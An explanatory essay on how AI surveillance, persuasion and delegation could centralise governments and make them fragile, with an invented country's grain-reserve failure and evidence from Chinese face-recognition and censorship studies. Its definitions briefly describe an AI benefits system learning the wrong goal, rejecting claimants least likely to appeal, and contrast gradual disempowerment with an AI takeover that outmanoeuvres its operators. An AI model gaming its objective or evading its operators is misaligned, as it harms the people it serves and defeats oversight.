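# How AI-driven political centralisation could make institutions fragile

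## How could AI make a government both stronger and more fragile?

Political centralisation means moving information and decisions from many people and bodies to a few. States have centralised for centuries, using tools such as censuses, tax registers, telegraphs and national police forces. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns from data to do work that used to need human judgement, gives central governments new tools. With AI, a government can watch a whole population cheaply and argue with citizens one at a time. It can also let AI make decisions on benefits, the economy and war that officials used to make.

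The worry is that such a government works well in ordinary times and fails badly when a system it depends on goes wrong. The argument runs as a chain of cause and effect:

1. Surveillance gets cheaper, so a government can follow far more people with far fewer officers.
2. AI systems that talk to citizens individually pull opinion towards whoever controls the systems.
3. Electoral competition weakens, because the opposition lacks the same data and tools and because organising against the government becomes riskier.
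4. Ministries give more decisions to AI systems, with fewer rivals around to object.
5. The caseworkers, auditors, reporters and judges who used to catch mistakes lose their jobs, their access or their nerve.
6. A system develops a fault, and nobody corrects it in time.

### An invented country

Suppose a country called Tarvia has 20 million people, competitive elections, a quarrelsome press and a slow civil service. After a series of bombings, a new government links the country's cameras, phone records and payment data, and uses an AI system to search them for people likely to cause trouble. Two hundred analysts now do work that once took ten thousand police officers. Crime and attendance at demonstrations both fall, and officials stop returning reporters' calls.

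In the third year, the government releases a free assistant app. It files tax returns, finds school places and explains new laws, and most adults start using it daily. It also answers questions about the government's record, tailoring each answer to the user's stated doubts. The opposition has no comparable app or data. The governing party wins the next two elections by growing margins, and the opposition's donors and best candidates gradually move on to other things.

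From the fifth year, the ministries hand over more of their work to a single AI model from one supplier. It scores benefit claims, manages the national grain reserve and advises the general staff on which border movements to respond to. A benefit claim that took six weeks now takes an hour. Officials still sign every decision, several hundred a day. The finance ministry dismisses two-thirds of the caseworkers, shuts the regional statistics offices and merges the audit office into the agency that runs the AI systems. Few people protest, because services are better than they have ever been.

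In the ninth year the supplier updates the model, and the software starts counting any grain depot that sends no report as full. The harvest is poor and many depots send nothing, but the national total still looks healthy, so the ministry buys no grain abroad. The benefits system uses the same total and marks claims of hunger in the north as probable fraud. The surveillance system flags northerners who post pictures of empty shops as agitators. Ten years earlier, a regional statistician would have telephoned a depot, a local paper would have photographed the empty silo, and an opposition member would have shown the photograph in parliament. Now ministers learn of the shortage in midwinter. They switch the system off and find that nobody left in the ministry knows how to run the reserve by hand. Thousands die. The police system still works and contains the riots, and the government is still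 in office in spring.

### Fragile, durable and other terms

Tarvia's government is both fragile and durable. An institution is fragile, or brittle, if it copes with ordinary strain but suffers disproportionate damage from a rare or unforeseen fault. The hungry winter is a sign of this fragility. A government is durable if it stays in power for a long time, and the quiet spring is a sign of this durability.

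Delegation means giving a decision to an AI system, whether or not a human formally approves the result. For example, Tarvian officials who sign several hundred decisions a day have delegated them, even if the statute requires human control.

An AI system misbehaves when it acts against its operators' intentions or the purpose of the law. The cause may be a simple error, as with the grain depots. The system may also have learned the wrong goal. For example, if developers reward a benefits system for closing cases quickly, it may learn to reject the claimants least likely to appeal. Or an insider or a foreign service may tamper with the model, its data or its instructions.

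### Why a fragile government can look stable

Voters and ministers judge institutions by ordinary years because nearly all years are ordinary, and this can badly mislead them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old benefits office makes 100 mistakes a year and each one harms 100 people, for a total of 10,000 people harmed. An automated office makes only 10 such mistakes and harms 1,000 people, but each year it also has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that harms a million. That fault adds an average of 50,000 people a year, so the automated office does about five times as much harm as the old one on average. Yet it has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of going ten years without the fault, in which case its records would show a tenfold improvement.

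*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes the same pattern without the numbers. AI could make fewer errors than people and still cause larger accidents if it underlies connected systems in which one failure can bring down the whole. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, presents this as a possibility worth planning for, just as NASA studies how a mission could go wrong without predicting that it will.

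The usual indicators of government performance don't help much in detecting fragility either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a state that has replaced much of its staff with AI and might look "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and better services. All of those gains could be real, but they don't show whether anyone would notice a false grain figure. An auditor who finds nothing for eight years looks like waste, and so does a fallback, meaning the staff, records and skills that an office needs to do its work with the AI system switched off. Complaints may also fall, either because people have less to complain about or because complaining has become dangerous, and it is hard for the central government to tell which.

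*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a single numerical goal grossly oversimplifies a society, and that top-down control undermines the capacity for social innovation. If so, a centralised government may also find it hard to improvise a recovery when its systems fail. This is a general claim about complex societies, though, and it surely applies to some countries more than others.

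### Where the idea came from

The pieces of this argument come from separate writers over about six years, and most of them were mainly worried about something else.

In *Persuasion Tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong that he labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that tools for changing minds could outpace the defences against them. These tools include software that analyses audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. They can learn from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists had to wait for slow and noisy signs of success. The movements with the most money and data would get the best tools. The likely result would be fewer, stronger and more uniform ideologies, in societies that are worse at noticing and solving their problems. Kokotajlo expected the change to be gradual and not massive,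 since defences would improve too. He covers persuasion and, loosely, the loss of error-correction, but says little about how ministries work.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) suggests, with considerable doubt, how AI could make political persuasion more effective. Barnes noted that persuasion was weak at the time. Canvassing appeared to have small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But no party has enough people to give every voter a patient and charming companion. AI could provide one, and its influence might be closer to that of an opinionated spouse than that of a leaflet.

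Barnes then sketched the world five and ten years out. In her pessimistic version, authoritarian states use AI tutors and companions to instil the correct ideology, power replaces evidence in determining what people believe, and the mismanagement of society, including its automated economy, grows more severe. In her central version, authoritarian states simply gain tighter control. In her optimistic version, their propaganda is so clumsy that citizens repeat it in public without believing it. She gave a 15 per cent chance that highly persuasive AI would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 30 per cent chance for a milder form, such as a companion with a partner's influence. She called these numbers "very made-up". Her pessimistic scenario still goes further than Kokotajlo's post, because it continues from persuasion to bad decisions by the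 state. A reader's comment beneath Barnes's essay described a more mundane route that doesn't need persuasive chatbots, in which AI cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold and doubles the effect of ordinary propaganda.

Garfinkel (2021) notes in *Is democracy a fad?* that dictatorship has been the normal form of government for most of the five thousand years since states appeared, and that democracy has been spreading for only about two hundred. He explains the change using the work of economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites concede democracy when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from revolt. Industrialisation contributed to both changes. Voters have less reason to demand that a car factory be divided up than an estate, because dividing a factory is harder and more wasteful, while crowded cities and mass armies gave ordinary people the means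 to threaten their rulers.

Automation would undo this bargain. Strikes lose their force when nobody needs the workers, machines can put down protests, and a population that lives on welfare payments has more reason to demand the redistribution that owners fear. Garfinkel therefore thinks a major decline of democracy is more likely than not, though over centuries. He admits that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm, and his examples of long trends that reversed, such as European witch-hunting, are selected cases rather than a systematic count. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is less pessimistic about advanced democracies. He argues that AI may widen inequality and raise social tension there, but that economic growth and the capacity of democratic governments to respond may soften the damage. Both writers address the weakening of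 political competition, and Garfinkel's argument does not depend on automated systems malfunctioning.

Kulveit and colleagues extended the concern to the economy, culture and the state together. People influence a state explicitly by voting, and implicitly because it needs taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and judges, any of whom can stall or refuse an order. If AI generates the tax revenue, staffs the security forces and drafts the laws, the state depends less on these people. States funded by oil already show this pattern, since they need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Governments still have strong reasons to replace people with AI, because rivals are doing it, it saves money, and software that its owners control does not build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

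Kulveit and colleagues agree with the fragility argument about surveillance, delegation and the loss of people who could object, but they disagree about where these lead. They fear institutions that keep running without serving anyone, so on their account the main problem in Tarvia is the quiet spring. They note that past regimes eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove even that limit.

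*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) gives the most detailed account of how institutions can fail to correct their mistakes. It uses an idea from political science, that an institution works as a loop. Citizens submit votes, petitions, complaints and lawsuits (input). Officials, legislators and courts turn these into decisions (processing). The institution then publishes its decisions and reasons in a form that people can understand and challenge (feedback), and their challenges become new input. AI can break this loop in seven ways.

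| Failure mode | Where it strikes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Public debate | Many people rely on a few similar models, and the range of arguments in circulation narrows |
| Belief reinforcement | Public debate | Personalised assistants agree with their users in private, and opinions harden |
| Congested bureaucracy | Processing | Cheap AI-written submissions swamp offices with a duty to read them |
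| Epistemic flood | Processing | Plausible content costs far less to produce than to check |
| Unauditable authority | Accountability | Nobody can verify a system's reasons, review its millions of decisions or get past its owner's secrecy |
| Normative centralisation | Accountability | A government buys a model and imports the developer's values with it |
| Power concentration | The whole loop | The state needs its citizens less and its AI suppliers more |

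Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood and power concentration would persist even if every model did exactly what its makers intended. A government can therefore lose its ability to correct mistakes even if no AI system misbehaves. The table also shows that a government that runs on a purchased model may gain power over its citizens while losing power to the supplier.

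The qualifier "to varying degrees" is necessary in the draft's claim that all seven failures are already visible. Robocalls with a cloned voice of Joe Biden reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024, but autonomous military systems are still largely in development, according to the draft. Some of the weakness also predates the technology. After the 2020 US election, activists swamped local election offices with records requests without needing advanced AI.

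Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also consider the objection that societies will adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that societies may have only years to make an adjustment that used to take decades, and that AI may also weaken their ability to adjust. This reply is convincing only if AI does weaken that ability, and quickly, which is the point in dispute. AI could also repair the loop. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI can make it easier to take part in politics and reveal agreement that partisan framing hides, as long as it supports discussion among citizens and leaves the decisions to them.

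### How this differs from a coup or an AI takeover

Tarvia's case differs from both a coup and a sudden AI takeover, the scenario that dominates writing on AI risk. In a coup, a small group plans to break the law and seize the ministries, and soldiers or officials can refuse to go along. In a sudden takeover, the culprit is an AI system with goals of its own that outmanoeuvres the people who run it. Tarvia's government bought each system legally, most of the purchases were popular, and several were sensible on their own. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the process needs no deliberate scheme or power grab. This makes it harder to resist in one respect, because there is no single moment when a judge or a general has to choose a side.

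The dangers can still make each other worse. A plotter who wants to seize Tarvia in the ninth year has to capture one agency and its software, whereas ten years earlier they would have needed thousands of people to cooperate.

### Why each link needs its own test

None of these works demonstrates the whole chain, and a series of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the full sequence would have about a 26 per cent chance (0.8 to the sixth power). The 80 per cent is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figures.

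The sum also leaves out the possibility that a country skips steps. A healthy democracy with a free press that automates its benefits office and dismisses its caseworkers is exposed to a fault like Tarvia's, even without mass surveillance or propaganda. So each step needs separate evidence: whether cameras and data suppress dissent, whether conversation with a machine changes votes, and whether the officials who approve an AI system's recommendations ever catch its errors.

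## How much does AI surveillance strengthen a government's control?

The best evidence comes from China, where face-recognition software appears to have made local protests less likely without stopping them. Researchers studying democracies have mostly described which surveillance systems the police have installed, and have not measured whether people protest less as a result.

### From a camera to an arrest

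An AI surveillance system works in five stages:

1. Cameras, phones, websites, payment apps and identity checks collect data.
2. Software links the records that belong to one person.
3. Software recognises something of interest in the data, such as a face in a crowd, a number plate or a banned phrase.
4. A statistical model or a simple rule predicts who is likely to cause trouble.
5. The system acts on the prediction, for example by cancelling a train ticket, or it alerts an officer who acts.

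*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how these stages fit together in China's Golden Shield Project, a police programme that the central government began funding in 2001. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and stations scan identity cards. The scans go to a population database and to a separate list of residents whom the police consider a threat. If a petitioner on that list books a ticket to Beijing, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Xu learned this last detail from a local official in Sichuan in 2015.

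Linking can also work without identity cards. Ball (2026) points out in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that anyone who has even once used an anonymous X account to log in to a delivery service has tied that account to a real name and perhaps a home address.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed people for nearly all of its surveillance. In 1988 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and an estimated 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives an earlier estimate of 174,000 collaborators. By BStU's figures, roughly one in 57 of the country's 16 million people worked for the Stasi. At that ratio, China would need about 25 million employees and collaborators.

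Software can do the first three stages with far fewer people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites an August 2018 contract in which one municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a face-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people, almost twice the population of East Germany. Xu adds that a large force of human agents can itself threaten a dictator, so a ruler who needs fewer of them is also safer from his own police.

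Surveillance and enforcement in China still need people. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, have done more to suppress dissent in China than cameras or AI. Police officers still inspect internet cafés to check that they record identity cards, and still visit Tibetans, Uyghurs and known dissidents in person. Weber expects drones and robots to take over much of this work, but Chinese police robots may currently only identify suspicious behaviour, not arrest anyone. For now, Pei's account seems closer to the truth.

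### Does face recognition reduce protest?

Police buy face recognition software where they expect trouble, so the cities with the most software would probably also have the most protests. Simply comparing them with cities that have little would make the software look useless even if it worked. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem.

They began with 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. The episodes include protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They then searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other public security bodies had signed with face-recognition firms.

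Police bought more of the software in the quarter after unrest, though the effect was modest. The average prefecture, an administrative area between a county and a province, had 2.4 episodes of unrest a quarter, but a few had so many that the standard deviation was about 18. After an increase of about 18 episodes, police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter.

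Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The weather helps to rule this out, because it affects how easily people can gather and police can deploy, and no police department controls it. Beraja and colleagues combined 18 weather measures, including rain, thunder and visibility, with a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Police also bought more face recognition after unrest that the weather had helped to cause. The estimated effect was nearly twice as large as in the simple comparison, but it depended somewhat on how the algorithm happened to divide the data. The median over a hundred divisions was only slightly above the simple estimate.

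The more important test used the same predictions to check whether the software reduces unrest. Suppose two prefectures have equally protest-prone weather, but the police in one already own more face-recognition software. If the software works, that prefecture should have less unrest. The table shows how the effect of protest-prone weather changed when a prefecture had one standard deviation more of each factor.

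| What the prefecture had more of | Effect of protest-prone weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | Weaker by about a quarter |
| Police face recognition combined with high-resolution cameras | Weaker by about half |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No clear change |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks | No clear change |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | No clear change |

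The result for hospitals and schools counts against the explanation that well-run cities both buy more technology and have less unrest. The result for cameras alone makes sense, since police can do little with recordings that nobody can search.

The evidence calls for caution because, unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random. The police forces that bought the most may have been better at preventing protests for some other reason. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot directly estimate the software's effect on unrest, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. The estimate is also imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from roughly no reduction to a reduction of about half.

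The data also have weaknesses. News reports miss some unrest, and officials who buy surveillance software may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also identified AI contracts by the firm that won them, and some of those firms, such as Hikvision, sell a lot of hardware, so some of the contracts they counted may not have been for AI. If protesters moved to a neighbouring prefecture with fewer cameras, unrest would seem to fall even though the national total stayed the same.

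Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce, not that it is the main reason for China's political stability. Their other main finding is that repression helps pay for better software. Firms that won a police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest released about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

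Some of those exports may help other governments control their own citizens. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. These imports coincide with a wider decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. This correlation doesn't show that the imports cause the decline, because a government that is already dismantling its courts may also be more likely to buy surveillance AI.

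### More arrests and less welfare

Xu predicted that digital surveillance would lead to more targeted repression and less generous public spending. A dictator who cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones has to buy off the whole public through welfare and public services, which political scientists call co-optation. This keeps moderates from joining the radicals, though it doesn't win over the radicals themselves. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

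Xu could test this because the Golden Shield Project reached different parts of China at different times. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and roughly 280 finished later. Xu compared how public security spending changed in the counties of the two groups. After 2005, the counties with completed systems spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than would otherwise have been expected, depending on the statistical method. These figures exclude the cost of the surveillance project itself, most of which the central government paid.

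The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and city districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu combined this timetable with records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than it would have without the cameras, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13. The result also holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

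Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties that completed the first phase early. Counties with the new cameras had about 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, although Xu found no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils. A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the slower growth, because the shortfall in spending on the public was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending. Xu concludes that better-informed dictatorships leave their citizens worse off.

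This is stronger evidence about digital surveillance in general than about AI. The first phase of the Golden Shield consisted mainly of databases, identity checks and keyword searches, and face recognition came later. The ministry had also honoured the 40 early prefectures for excellent work, so their police may have been unusually keen to begin with. Xu's statistical checks reduce this worry but can't remove it. By 2017 the difference in political prisoners had disappeared. The police may already have arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or the remaining ones may have learned to hide.

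Xu found that security budgets grew, while Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. AI may make each opponent cheaper to find and still raise the total cost of control, because the police find more opponents and then have to detain them, try them and watch their friends.

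### Budgets, law and public mood

Bigger police forces do not seem to explain the fall in unrest, since the effect of face recognition hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for past police hiring and local government revenue. A similar explanation is harder to rule out for Xu's results. Xu measured budgets during the first phase of the Golden Shield and prisoners during the second, so it is unclear whether the cameras led to the arrests directly or led to larger budgets, which then paid for the arrests.

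Chinese counties all share the same national laws, so differences in national law cannot explain why some changed more than others. But law matters a great deal for whether these results apply elsewhere. After Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, Congress restricted the collection of phone records in 2015. Over the same period, Xu notes, digital surveillance in dictatorships continued to grow. No independent court or opposition party in China could have cancelled the purchases behind the Chinese estimates, and a democracy with the same software might well see a smaller effect.

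Greater satisfaction could also explain why people protested less, but this seems unlikely because satisfaction would have to have risen where the police bought face recognition but not where hospitals and schools did. Xu also found that public spending grew more slowly where surveillance was more advanced, which is further evidence against this explanation, although those figures come from earlier years.

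### What governments use now

China's surveillance network has grown a lot since the period Beraja and colleagues studied. Weber puts the number of cameras at 700 million, or one for every two citizens. Two regional data-sharing projects, around Beijing and Shanghai, cover areas with about 283 million people, a fifth of the population.

The newest addition is the large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, the Chinese government uses these models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The censorship is the easiest part for outsiders to check. StratNews Global reports that ASPI tested Chinese models on 200 images and found that they censored politically sensitive pictures as well as text. Weber writes that police can also use language models at the recognition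 stage, to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie, without first needing a special program.

Some Chinese cities are also starting to automate the final stage. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as its first two sites. Humans still set its goals and approve the crucial decisions. Weber describes a hypothetical scenario in which such a system bans protesters from public transport and warns their friends to avoid them. He also expects the Communist Party to set up a national command centre.

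The use of AI surveillance against particular groups is better documented. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in six countries, using audits, leaked screenshots, procurement notices and press investigations. In Xinjiang, a police platform combines biometric, medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs, and officials use it to select people for detention. In Moscow, the metro introduced face recognition as a convenient way to pay. By 2022, police had detained 141 residents for protesting after the system identified them. Some past protesters say officers arrested them just before public holidays, though they had no protest planned.

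The same comparison includes democracies. In the United States, the company FlockSafety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and police can check the plates against national databases. Businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own much of the data. According to investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, informal sharing has let federal agents get round state laws that restrict access. Officers have to record a reason for each search, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live face recognition, and external auditors found that the operators have wide freedom to decide when its use is proportionate.

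US federal agencies also legally buy bulk datasets, according to Ball, a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s coverage of the Snowden leaks. An agency that buys data doesn't need its own cameras or officers to collect it, and AI can then link the records to individuals. Ball mentions the purchases in an imagined crackdown on protesters, where the FBI runs hundreds of fake accounts to get into their group chats and mass arrests follow. The fake accounts and arrests are fictional, but Ball presents the purchases as current practice, without indicating their scale in the scenario.

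None of this shows that democracies now control dissent as China does. Sania and colleagues deliberately looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left for later research the features that restrain them. They also chose six cases with enough public documentation, so their results can't show how common abuse is. Operators have formally shut down only one of the six, a system for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam, which the city abandoned after audits found bias.

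### Where the systems fall short

Surveillance often works less well than its sellers and critics suggest. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA struggled to justify its mass collection of data. According to Ball, the only result it could show for billions of dollars was finding a single $8,500 donation to the Somali armed group al-Shabab. It had collected far more data than it could analyse. Ball believes that AI has removed this obstacle and that only policy and budgets now prevent total surveillance.

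China's experience suggests that a government's control also depends on how well its surveillance systems are engineered. Weber reports that cities and provinces bought their systems from different firms, and that these systems are not always compatible. Even within one city, police software often can't exchange data with other services. The systems' predictions are also a weakness. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that models trained on data from frightened people produce false alarms and distorted signals.

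A crude surveillance system can still do great harm. Sania and colleagues report that the Xinjiang platform collects data with advanced computer vision but uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. The officials who run it do not need accurate predictions if they are willing to lock up many innocent people. Inaccurate predictions therefore protect citizens only where officials have to justify arrests.

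Surveillance has failed most clearly against large crowds. In November 2022, thousands of people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's covid lockdowns, probably the largest anti-government demonstrations there since 1989. The biggest were in Shanghai, where people gathered to mourn ten victims of a fire more than 3,000 kilometres away. Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province joined a harmless craze for cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities had watched it for weeks but failed to anticipate how big it would get. Neither crowd seems to have depended on a few known organisers, the people surveillance is best at finding. Beraja and colleagues measured mostly local episodes of unrest, and a system that reduces those by a quarter may do much less against anger that spreads across the country in a weekend.

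## Does a government that watches everyone learn what it needs to know?

A government with enough cameras can find almost anyone but still misjudge what people think or, as with the Henan cyclists, how many will turn up. Finding a known dissident at a station requires a good photograph and fast software. Governing also requires knowing, for example, whether people are angry, whether the grain is in the depots and whether last year's policy worked. Much of this information comes from citizens and officials, who may change what they say once they know a machine is recording them.

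### Why more data can mean less knowledge

The economist Timur Kuran argued that revolutions surprise almost everyone because people hide their real political views when stating them is dangerous. He called this preference falsification. Suppose ten neighbours all dislike the government. Each of the two boldest would protest if one other person did, the third if two did, the fourth if three did, and so on up to the tenth, who would need to see nine. Nobody protests, so all ten look loyal to an observer. Then one of the boldest loses her savings and protests alone. The other bold neighbour joins her, then the third, and soon all ten are protesting, although nine of them feel the same as they did the day before.

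In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) gives East Germany and Tunisia as examples of regimes that fell unexpectedly because of anger they hadn't seen, even though East Germany had a huge secret police.

Surveillance can make people hide more. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that governments gain extra obedience by exaggerating what their AI can do, because people who think they might be watched behave as if they are. The government then records loyalty that people show because of its threats.

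Officials also hide things, because their careers depend on the figures they send upwards. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, describe how Beijing promoted local officials for fast economic growth, and how many of them manipulated the statistics or left debt and pollution to their successors. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting disease. When covid appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials bypassed the system and, until important political meetings were over, kept announcing that there were no new cases. Software trained on reports like these will learn the officials' version. Officials can also exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

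In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners would struggle even if everyone told them the truth, because much of the knowledge they need is held by people on the spot. A haulier knows that his lorry will come back half empty on Thursday, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. By the time a planning office had collected these facts, most would be out of date. Market prices let firms respond to such facts without a central office collecting them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know why.

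The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that states often simplify what they govern so that officials can count it. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which made the timber easy to measure. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did much worse, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy, neither of which they had recorded in their tables.

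### What AI can see that a planner could not

The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested the opposite in 2018. In a passage that Farrell quotes, he wrote that concentrating all information in one place was dictatorships' main handicap in the twentieth century but may become their decisive advantage in the twenty-first.

A government that watches everyone can learn some of what it needs to know. Hayek's planners had clerks, telegrams and monthly totals, whereas an AI system can read every invoice in a country and compare satellite pictures of every field, so it doesn't need to reduce a district to an average. More data also improves some AI systems. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes research suggesting that Chinese firms use the surveillance data they handle for the police to develop more sophisticated face recognition. Machines can also replace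 some of the officials who had reasons to lie. A weight sensor in every Tarvian grain depot, with an alarm for any sensor that stopped transmitting, would probably have prevented the famine.

This reply is strongest for physical facts that sensors can measure and people can't easily fake. It is weaker for opinions, which people can withhold, and for some of the knowledge Hayek had in mind. A baker may not know how much she would pay for flour until she runs short and has to choose. If the state sets the price and rations the flour, she never makes that choice, so the AI has nothing to record.

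### Yang's experiment on Chinese censorship

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* whether repression damages the data that a repressive government's AI learns from. He studied censorship. Typically, people label some posts as politically sensitive, and a model learns which words and phrases go with that label, then scores new posts. If frightened users avoid a subject, the training data will contain few examples of it, and the model will learn little about recognising it.

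Farrell gives the fullest account of the method. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored them with a real political-sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. He found that accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the drop was larger in political crises, when people reveal their true preferences. So the software can perform well for years and then fail in a crisis, when the government most wants it to work.

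Yang then tried adding more posts from the same censored network, which barely helped because they had the same gaps. Adding posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users, who discussed similar subjects without the same censorship, improved accuracy significantly, although Farrell does not say by how much. A reader of Farrell's essay compared this to a communist world that would still need one capitalist country to know what things should cost.

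The experiment measures how well software recognises sensitive text, not how well a government understands its citizens. The two are related, because officials can't learn from a complaint that their software fails to recognise. The results also don't carry over to every kind of surveillance, since people can stop writing about strikes far more easily than they can hide their faces from cameras.

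Newer AI may already include some of the second remedy, because large language models usually learn from text written in many countries. But most Chinese text comes from a censored internet. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu Baike, the government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained software on each encyclopedia to represent words as numbers, based on the words that appear near them. The two resulting sets of word embeddings associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom, collective action and figures from Chinese history.

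China also requires companies to censor the models they offer at home, and this can interfere with ordinary work. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist, tells Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that she was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a family visit to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and the application deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices. Margaret Roberts, Yang's co-author, says in the same interview that DeepSeek refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A ministry that used such a model to review petitions or court cases could have the same problems. Pan says nobody knows how common they are.

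### When a system's mistakes confirm themselves

Besides missing some data, a government affects the data it collects next when it acts on its systems' outputs. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police patrolled the first more heavily last year and made 60 arrests there and 40 in the second. If they allocate patrols using a model trained on these arrests, 60 per cent go to the first district. The police again make about 60 arrests there, and the prediction looks correct. If they also send their spare officers wherever the model predicts the most trouble, the gap in arrests grows.

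Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that this kind of error is worse under authoritarian rule. Democracies make it too, but people harmed by a biased system can protest, sue or vote, and sometimes they succeed. In an authoritarian state, the leader's beliefs affect which data a system uses, what goal it is given and how officials interpret the results. Nobody outside the system is free to say that the first district is no different from the second. The leader then sees statistics that look neutral but reflect his own prejudices, and he may commit further to a bad policy.

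Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty partly fits this pattern. He credited big data and AI for its success, but later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures. Some of these families fell back into poverty, and Xi questioned whether uniform numerical targets were right. The technology didn't prevent the deception, though it doesn't seem to have caused it either, and Xi did eventually find out.

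Farrell later wrote that the essay's bold arguments are better described as "plausibility claims", and he regards Yang's experiment as a serious test of a similar idea. Most of the essay's Chinese examples show that authoritarian governments struggle to get good information, which was true long before AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model of a similar spiral without AI. Repression makes a dictator safer today but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore values loyalty over competence in his subordinates and becomes more likely to make a disastrous choice. If AI makes repression easier, it could speed up this spiral even if every system works as intended.

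### How dictators get honest information anyway

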